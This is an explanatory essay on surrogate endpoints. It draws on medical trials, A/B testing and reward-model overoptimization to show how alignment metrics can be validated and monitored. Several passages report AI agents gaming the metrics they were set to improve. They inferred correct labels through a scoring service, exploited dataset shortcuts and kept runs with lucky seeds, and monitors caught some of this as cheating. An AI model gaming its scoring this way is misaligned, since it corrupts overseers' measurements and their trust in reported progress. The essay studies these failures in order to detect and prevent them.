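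The proxy predicted deaths, and the drugs improved it in the patients CAST admitted, but neither fact showed how the drugs would affect the death rate. Without a placebo group, doctors might have blamed the extra deaths on the patients' heart disease.

### How the surrogate paradox arises

Statisticians call this pattern the *surrogate paradox*. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, it occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging the risk of the paradox in advance.

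The first question is whether the treatment might harm the patient in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each irregular beat per hour adds 0.5 percentage points to a patient's risk of death. A drug that removes eight irregular beats per hour then lowers the risk by 4 points. If the drug also disturbs the heart in another way that adds 9 points, the patient's risk rises by 5 points overall.

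The second is whether something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome. A damaged heart could both produce irregular beats and kill the patient. Suppressing the beats would then leave the damage in place. In the example with C, capability is the common cause.

Finally, VanderWeele asks whether the treatment improves the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, irregular beats are harmless to 80, and the drug removes ten per hour from each of them. In the other 20, each extra beat per hour adds 1 percentage point to the risk of death, and the drug adds five. On average, patients have seven fewer irregular beats per hour, but the drug causes one extra death. This can happen even if the drug affects survival only through the beats and nothing else distorts the comparison.

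Safety training could fail in the same way. It might greatly reduce harmful actions in scenarios the model recognises as artificial, where they hurt nobody, and slightly increase them in situations it takes to be real. A test made up mostly of such artificial scenarios would then show an improvement even though users were worse off.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year CAST's organisers stopped testing the two drugs, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote his definition, which requires a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome as well. Researchers usually check four conditions. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, they are:

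1. The treatment changes the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
2. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Prentice stated the last condition for outcomes that happen at some point in time, such as death. He wrote it as λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S), where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time *t* among people who haven't yet had it.

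The fourth condition, the most demanding, implies that two models with the same alignment score should be equally safe, however their developers trained them. Kutasov and colleagues compared two datasets that led to matching test scores but different results on their broader audit, so the condition fails in this case if we treat the audit as the target.

The fourth condition is hard to verify because researchers have to rule out any remaining effect of the treatment on the outcome after accounting for the surrogate, and a single trial usually has too few patients for that. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this problem as a reason for combining several trials. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also points out that meeting the criteria doesn't prove a causal link, because they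 don't account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

### Comparing effects across many trials

In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians proposed treating each trial as one data point. For trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome, βᵢ. They then fit a line across the trials:

βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + error

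The slope γ₁ is how much the effect on the outcome changes for each extra unit of effect on the surrogate. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome (the βs) that is explained by the effects on the surrogate (the αs). If R² is close to 1, researchers can predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes very well and still fail this test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses women who received drugs for breast cancer before surgery. Those whose surgical samples contained no remaining tumour went on to have relapses, other cancer events or deaths at 44% of the rate of the other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour clearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later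 events (95% interval 0% to 25%). Women with easily treated cancers probably tend both to clear the tumour and to stay well, whichever drug they receive.

Another explanation is that doctors act on the surrogate. If they give more aggressive treatment to women whose tumours haven't cleared, those women may do as well as the rest. AI developers do something similar when a model scores badly on a safety test and they fix it before release. The released models could then be equally safe despite very different first scores, and the test would seem not to predict safety in real use, even though its results led developers to fix the worst models.

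Some surrogates do pass this test. In HER2-positive early breast cancer, the time until relapse or death had a trial-level R² of 0.85 with overall survival (95% interval 0.67 to 1.00), after Buyse and colleagues excluded one outlying trial. It takes about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could roughly halve the length of a trial.

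A good surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed had an R² of 0.98 with survival across 10 trials, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues cite this as an example of how new treatments given after the disease progresses can weaken the link.

Researchers sometimes judge a surrogate valid without applying this method. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed studies of this common surrogate and found 47 that judged it valid. Only 24 of them reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

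### Learning from past product tests

Internet companies have the same problem on a larger scale. They run A/B tests, which randomly show users either the old or a new version of a product. The outcome they care about, such as long-term growth, takes a long time to measure and rarely changes by a detectable amount, but they have records of many earlier experiments.

*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) uses records from ShareChat, a short-video platform, to count how often each candidate metric showed an effect when there was none, missed a real effect, or pointed in the wrong direction. The last error is the most dangerous for a team that optimises the metric. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses past results to find the weighted combination of metrics that works best as a proxy in future tests.

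This research has also found a trade-off between how sensitive a proxy is in the short term and how well it detects movements in the long-term outcome (*Pareto optimal proxy metrics*, 2023). Alignment metrics probably involve a similar trade-off, because a test that responds to every change in training is attractive for daily work but may be responding to changes that don't matter.

An alignment team could start now to log every method it tries, including the failures, along with each method's effect on each metric. It could add better measurements of the target when they become available. A log of only the successful methods would leave out cases where the proxy rose but the target didn't.

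### A procedure for alignment

With these tools, a team could test a tracking claim as follows:

1. Take several copies of one model and train one of them in the usual way as a control.
2. Train the others with methods that work in different ways, including some that you expect to improve only the proxy.
3. Measure how much each method changes the proxy (x) and a costlier measure of the target (y), compared with the control. The costlier measure could be an audit by people with full access to the model.
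4. Fit a line to the results and calculate the uncertainty of its slope.
5. Repeat the test on other models.

It is best to train each method more than once and measure the proxy and the target on separate runs. Otherwise a lucky run can improve both measurements and make the proxy look better than it is. Random error in the proxy measurement alone makes the proxy look worse. If a third of the variation in measured proxy gains is noise, the estimated slope will on average be a third too small.

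These invented results are percentage-point reductions in harmful behaviour on a cheap test and in an expensive audit:

| Method | Cheap test (x) | Audit (y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 3 |
| E | 10 | 6 |

The slope is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = 18 / 40 = 0.45

so each point gained on the test goes with about half a point on the audit. The correlation is 0.74, which sounds strong. But the points lie about 1.49 from the line (the residual standard deviation), so the slope has a standard error of 1.49 / √40, or 0.24. With only five methods, the 95% interval is 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.30 to 1.20. The results are compatible with gains that carry over in full and also with gains on the test that make the audit result slightly worse. Without method E, the slope would be only 0.20.

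If the team had tested 20 methods over the same range, with the same scatter about the line, the interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.70. The team could also calculate what Weir and Taylor describe as the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest gain on the proxy from which researchers can predict a gain on the target. In this example it is about 6 points at 95% confidence. With five methods there is no such threshold, because the line is too uncertain to predict a gain on the audit from even a very large gain on the test.

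A proxy with a slope below 1 can still be useful, but the target improves less than the proxy does. Yu and colleagues similarly warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

AI researchers can train identical copies of a model, one with each method, and compare the results directly. This is an advantage over doctors, who can give a patient only one of two treatments at a time.

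Alignment researchers are worse off in another way, because they have few independent methods. Five versions of the same training recipe with slightly different data are closer to one method than to five, so the interval calculated above would be too narrow for such a set.

They also lack a final outcome to count, such as death. The audit is itself a proxy and may share the errors of the test it checks, so a steep slope shows only that gains on that test carry over to a better proxy.

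Researchers worry most about more capable models that don't exist yet, and these could respond to training in ways that today's models don't. Buyse and colleagues give a similar warning about medicine, where a surrogate validated on older drugs may fail for a drug that works in a new way. Even today's models can respond differently to the same method. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, gave three frontier models the same instructions for helping users check the models' answers. In blind ratings of 180 transcripts covering four sets of instructions, these instructions raised one model to the top score for this behaviour and had no measurable effect on another. Testing only the first model would have led researchers to greatly overestimate how widely the instructions work.

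### Predicting behaviour after release

For common kinds of misbehaviour, developers can count how often a model misbehaves in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI could predict these rates for its own models. It is the most detailed study of the question so far.

The method takes real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has the new model write another. A language-model grader checks the new response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and compared the method with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which uses prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.

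The two could be compared on nine kinds of forbidden content across three successive releases. These four cases show how differently they can behave:

| Content and releases | Real use, per 100,000 responses | Challenging Prompts, % unsafe | Simulation, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 15.9 → 2.1 | 37.9 → 27.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8 → 4.1 | 26.1 → 14.3 |
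| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6 → 3.9 | 56.2 → 37.8 |

In the last case, both predicted an improvement and the real rate rose by about two-thirds.

In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it found no unsafe responses from any model and so predicted no change. The two methods differed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Even if the cases were independent, all five would favor the same method by chance about 6% of the time. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

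Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This mostly reflects lasting differences in how common the behaviours are. Harassment is always far more common than extremism, so even a forecast of no change could do well, much as capability produced the 0.8 in the earlier example. We can test how well a method predicts changes by correlating the logarithms of the predicted and real changes in the published rates. Over the 23 cases where no rate is zero, that correlation is only about 0.5 for the simulation and 0.6 for Challenging Prompts. The simulation's advantage therefore seems to come more from predicting the direction of change and covering behaviour that the older test misses than from predicting the size of a change.

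The hardest baseline to beat was a forecast that the rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, although its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The simulation did better than the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

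OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

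The study was partly preregistered. The forecasts the team filed before GPT-5.4's release did not significantly beat either the previous rate (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The team then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. These beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006), but the p-value rose to 0.047 after the team corrected errors in the comparison. The team says this result shouldn't count as confirmation.

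Developers also can't easily tell how much of a change in real use comes from the new model. The median behaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changes its instructions to the model and users change what they ask. A developer could separate the new model's effect from these other causes with an A/B test that gives randomly chosen users the old model for a few weeks after the release.

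Outsiders can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent auditor could therefore use public conversations to help compare models, though the typical error was larger than with private ones.

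Each release combines many changes in training, so these results can't show whether any one method works. But a team could run the simulation on copies of a model trained with different methods, and use it as the more resource-intensive measure in the procedure above. This would work for common problems that the grader can recognise. The same grader produces both the forecast and the real rate, so a deception it can't detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. OpenAI also says the simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which would include most of the catastrophic actions that alignment researchers want to prevent.

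## Monitoring a metric while people or AI agents optimise it

A proxy can pass every test described so far and still fail later, because those tests cover only the methods researchers had at the time. People or AI agents optimising the proxy then search for new methods that score highly. AI agents have expanded this search, since they can try hundreds of methods in the time a research team needs to try a few. Researchers therefore have to keep checking a proxy for as long as anyone optimises it.

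### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can stop tracking its target once people optimise the measure.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from measurement error, so it affects every imperfect measure. The method with the highest score is usually both good and lucky, so its true quality is lower than its score suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study described below, Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that their agents' best scores are biased upwards, because each is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

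*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks its target over the usual range but not at extreme values. For example, longer answers may be better among the examples used to train a reward model. The reward model then gives longer answers higher scores, and a language model optimised against it writes answers far longer than anyone wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions this happening in its experiments.

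In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the target. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios modelled on the blackmail test, its score on that test improved but its results on the broader audit didn't.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent that has its own goals and knows how the proxy will be used. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly untrue story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. In alignment research, AI agents told to raise a score have used the scoring service to work out the correct answers.

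### How much of a selected gain is real

Suppose a team tries 100 methods on one model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose also that the proxy and the target are both normally distributed across methods, with a correlation of 0.6. The highest of 100 proxy scores will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the expected target value is the correlation times the proxy value, so the chosen method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the target (0.6 × 2.5). The improvement is real, but the proxy overstates it by about one standard deviation.

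The 0.6 has to be the correlation between methods, which trial-level validation estimates, not the correlation between existing models.

A formula from Gao and colleagues shows where the rest of the score comes from. If the proxy is the target plus independent normal noise with a mean of zero, then

expected target gain = proxy gain × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise))

With a correlation of 0.6, the target accounts for 36% of the proxy's variance. If the target's standard deviation is 1 point, the proxy's is 1.67 points. The winning method scores about 4.2 points above average on the proxy, of which 1.5 points come from the target and 2.7 from noise.

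Trying more methods still helps under these assumptions, though each additional method helps less. The best of 10,000 methods would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average on the target, compared with 1.5 for the best of 100.

### Rare, large errors

More selection keeps helping in this example because very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. A very high score is therefore unlikely to come from error alone. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential, a huge error isn't much rarer than a large one, so the highest scores may come almost entirely from error.

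Suppose a score measures the target perfectly, except that one method in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. Over the range in this table, the bug acts like a heavy-tailed error:

| Methods tried | Average target gain with normal noise (correlation 0.6) | Average target gain with the rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
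| 100 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With 10 methods, there is a 1% chance that at least one triggers the bug. With 10,000, about ten do, and the one with the largest bonus ranks first. On average, its true quality is no better than that of a method picked at random. A team that tested this proxy on a few dozen methods would probably conclude that it was excellent.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. Let V be the target, X the error and t the score a method must reach. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as t rises,

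E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

Very strong selection then produces no gain. They also proved that if the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected target value grows without limit.

Both proofs assume that the error is independent of the target, an assumption Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of an alignment proposal that gets a high rating by manipulating the expert who judges it, which is nothing like random noise. The post itself notes that without independence, selection can produce something worse than a random choice, even if the evaluator is unbiased on average.

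Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One reward model gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. This suggests that heavy-tailed error isn't a problem for these reward models, but it provides little evidence about bugs in research software or about agents that search for such bugs.

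### The peak in the true score

Gao and colleagues measured how the true score changes as optimisation continues. They couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

One form of optimisation was *best-of-n* selection, where a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original distribution. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed this formula:

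R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. When *d* is 3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 22,000, the true score has fallen to 0.75. The proxy score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the proxy would not see the peak.

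Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d) fitted better. Larger proxy models had a lower β. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often use as a safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the early shortfall in the true score mainly to regressional Goodhart, where the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal. It attributes the later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation produces unusual outputs for which the proxy no longer tracks the goal. The models tested weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, so the paper warns that such manipulation, called adversarial Goodhart, could break the pattern. The gold model that supplies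 the true score may also differ from what people want.

Later work has extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

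√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation can't help without more data. Extra data helps slowly too. In the simplest version of the theory, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 37%.

They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted much better than growth proportional to M or √M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. These experiments also used a model in place of people, so the exact curve may not hold for human preferences.

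### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an experiment in which AI agents optimised a single alignment metric. The agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem represents a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student model had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better.

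The metric was *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on the correct labels. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 65% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and see the PGR. Wen and colleagues accept that this unlimited scoring essentially turned the test set into a validation set.

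The agents also raised the score in ways the researchers had neither intended nor predicted. They found shortcuts in the datasets that let them ignore the teacher. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct. They also tried many random seeds and kept the lucky ones, and they used the scoring service to work out some of the correct labels. These are cases of causal, regressional and adversarial Goodhart. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks.

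Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up. But the score of 0.97 is probably still somewhat too high, because it is the highest of many scores on a test the agents could consult freely.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the best methods on maths and coding datasets that had not been used to develop them, allowing changes only to their settings. The top method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was about twice the best human-tuned one. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the student's own untrained judgements, which were much weaker for code. The top method's success is good evidence that the agents had found more than quirks of the chat data.

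A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects them. Wen and colleagues say these preferences were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect they drew out the preferences badly, because they asked the model for a one-token choice between A and B without letting it reason first. They also think the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the original models and data.

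This trial is weaker evidence against the agents' work than it may seem. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical account says it used one with a PGR of 0.78, not the one that reached 0.97.

The most useful warning for people who design metrics is that different test data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut no longer works there. Methods that exploited shortcuts in the maths and coding data also passed the *out-of-distribution* test, which used different kinds of examples from the training data. The test coding problems were harder than the training problems but came from the same collection, and popular answers to maths problems probably tend to be right in many datasets.

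### Ten failures and better safeguards

Chen and colleagues gave a new group of agents a harder set of metrics. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. The study differed from the April experiment in several ways that matter for Goodhart's law:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
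| Metric to optimise | One PGR score | Three to five benchmarks for each failure |
| What agents submitted | Predictions for the test examples | A trained model |
| Held-out data | Scored as often as agents liked | A benchmark the agents never saw and got no scores from |
| Check on the method | Researchers looked for gaming | AI monitors reviewed the code before training and looked for cheating afterwards |
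| Further tests | New datasets and a production trial | Multi-turn audits and larger models |

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting one benchmark.

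The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so it could no longer serve as the final test. They used Petri instead, a tool that uses one language model to invent scenarios and question another over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

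These results are more reassuring than the April ones, but the safeguards may not be the reason. The agents were newer, the tasks were different, and many of the tasks already had published solutions that agents could build on. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general capability, but each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every one passed. If the methods had no real effect on this score and the cases were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰). The cases aren't fully independent, because some share a model, but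 the pattern suggests a real loss that the individual checks missed.

The monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun the same approach, hoping to get a better score by chance, and one of these reached the top three for its failure. No cheating method became a reported result. But the 39 include only the cases the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

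In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself this time, so the audit no longer provided independent evidence that the model was safer.

### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure is our own combination of safeguards from these experiments and the tests described earlier. The evidence for the individual parts is stronger than the evidence for the whole procedure.

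1. **Build a target panel.** Choose several measures that are closer to the target than the proxy is, even if they are expensive. They should use different examples, judges and sources of data from the proxy. Keep them out of development, and don't let the people or agents who optimise the proxy see them.
2. **Limit its use.** Decide in advance when to run the panel, such as after every 50 methods, and have someone outside the project run it. Tell the project team only whether it may continue. Use the panel to decide when to stop, never to choose between methods.
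3. **Plot the proxy against the panel.** For each check, put the proxy gain since the start on one axis and the panel gain on the other.
4. **Set a divergence threshold.** Before starting, decide how far the panel gain may fall below what the proxy gain predicts.
5. **Stop when the results cross it.** Pause optimisation, find the cause and return to the last version that passed.

The limits in step 2 matter because each choice based on the panel favours options that scored well by luck and makes the panel less independent. Limiting submissions isn't enough. In April, caps prevented gaming only when they were as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With larger caps, agents used their submissions more carefully and still gamed the metric. Giving agents no scores from the panel is safer.

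For step 4, a team can calculate

shortfall = b × proxy gain − panel gain

where *b* is the panel gain expected for each point of proxy gain, estimated from earlier trial-level validation. The threshold should be above the smallest reliable difference for the panel, with some allowance for uncertainty in *b*. It also has to allow for repeated checks. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one. Reducing the chance to 0.5% per check brings the total down to about 5%.

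A stricter threshold makes a check more likely to miss real problems, as the capability check in the August study did. The team can remedy this with a larger panel that has more examples and more training runs. They should also look at the direction of results across checks, since several small falls in a row can be informative even if none crosses the threshold.

When the results do cross it, the team should first retrain the current version with new seeds and score it on new examples. The right response depends on what this and further checks show:

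| What the team finds | Likely form | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy gain shrinks on new seeds and examples | Regressional | Correct the score and use more runs in future |
| Earlier versions improved both measures, but later ones improved only the proxy | Extremal | Return to the earlier version and collect data on the new range |
| The method raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the target | Causal | Reject the method and add tests where that route doesn't work |
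| An agent exploited the scoring system | Adversarial | Discard the affected results, remove the access and inspect the agent's other work |

This investigation reveals part of the panel to the team, so that part needs replacing. The team can add the replaced measures to the proxy, which may help, since agents in the August study did better with several benchmarks than with one.

### Applying it to a sparse autoencoder project

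Chanin's *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes a project that could use this procedure. Chanin asked Claude to improve SAEs on the synthetic model described earlier, which has 16,384 planted features. The best published design had an F1 of 0.88. Claude raised it to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with some hints from Chanin. The average similarity between latents and planted directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

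Chanin suspects that Claude over-optimised for this one synthetic model. The change that impressed him most, which came from a 2010 paper, makes the encoder correct its first estimate of which latents are active. On real language models, this change seems to break at the setting that worked on the synthetic data, and at weaker settings he can't distinguish its effect from noise. Even on the synthetic data, more than three rounds of correction raised explained variance but made the latents match the planted features less closely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen the same pattern in Matching Pursuit SAEs.

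For a project like this, the proxy is F1 on the synthetic model, and the target is how well the latents match the features of a real language model. The panel could have three parts:

- hidden synthetic models with different feature frequencies and correlations, including some with curved features
- RAVEL and sae-probes on a real language model, with several training seeds
- a test of whether the latents predict the effects of interventions that the team chose in advance

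The hidden synthetic models are cheap, so the team could use them at every check. But Chanin estimates that properly evaluating one change on real models can cost more than $1,000 in computing, so the team might run the other two parts only at a few planned points.

Suppose earlier experiments suggest that each point of F1 gained on the agents' benchmark brings 0.75 points on the hidden models, and the team sets the threshold at 0.02. These invented results use F1 scores similar to Chanin's:

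| Version | F1, agents' benchmark | F1, hidden models | Expected gain on hidden models | Actual gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.88 | 0.86 | | | |
| A | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.048 |

Version C has the best score on the agents' benchmark, but its shortfall is more than twice the threshold. The team would pause the agents and retrain B and C with new seeds. If the difference remained, it would add the changes made since B one at a time to find which lowered the score on the hidden models.

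If the cause were extra rounds of correction in the encoder, the team could return to B and limit the number of rounds. It should also run the tests on a real language model before using B, because B's good results so far come only from synthetic data. It could then add the hidden synthetic models to the agents' benchmark, but it would need to build new hidden models before the next check.

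## Deciding how far a field should steer by its metrics

A team that monitors a metric well still has to decide how much the metric should influence which projects people start, fund and abandon. Alignment researchers argued about this in August 2025, after Marks proposed a metric for *alignment auditing*, which means investigating a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour.

### Marks's proposal

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks defines an auditing researcher's job as building tools that make auditing agents more successful on a standard set of test models. For example, researchers who work on *model diffing*, or finding out how two models differ, typically try a new technique on a few models and see whether the results look right. Marks would instead have them give the technique to an agent and measure whether the agent more often discovers, for example, that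 a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

His reasons are mostly about how the field works without such a number. Researchers get little feedback until they publish a paper and see how people receive it, and newcomers don't know what to work on. Nobody can tell which research directions are working, so people argue about them instead. The field therefore relies on a few leaders, who have limited time and disagree with one another. A shared score would help with all of these problems within auditing, but it wouldn't help a funder choose between auditing and another kind of safety research.

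Marks claimed only that his metric had the right shape. At the time, researchers had one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and he set several conditions for relying on the score:

- Researchers need more and better test models, which resemble the misaligned models that developers might really produce.
- Some tests should use natural flaws. An agent could look for reward hacking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or for sycophancy in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, with the problems that users found after release as the answer key.
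- Researchers should develop their agents on different models from those they use for the final test. Someone who knows the hidden flaw can easily nudge an agent towards it by accident.
- The test models have to change as AI systems and training methods change.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that "numbers-go-up science" is a contradiction in terms. He argued that great science produces new ontologies, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to raise, he argued, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. Ngo also thinks that some of the problems on Marks's list are healthy, because newcomers to a confusing field should be unsure what to work on, and good scientists get their feedback by testing predictions against reality.

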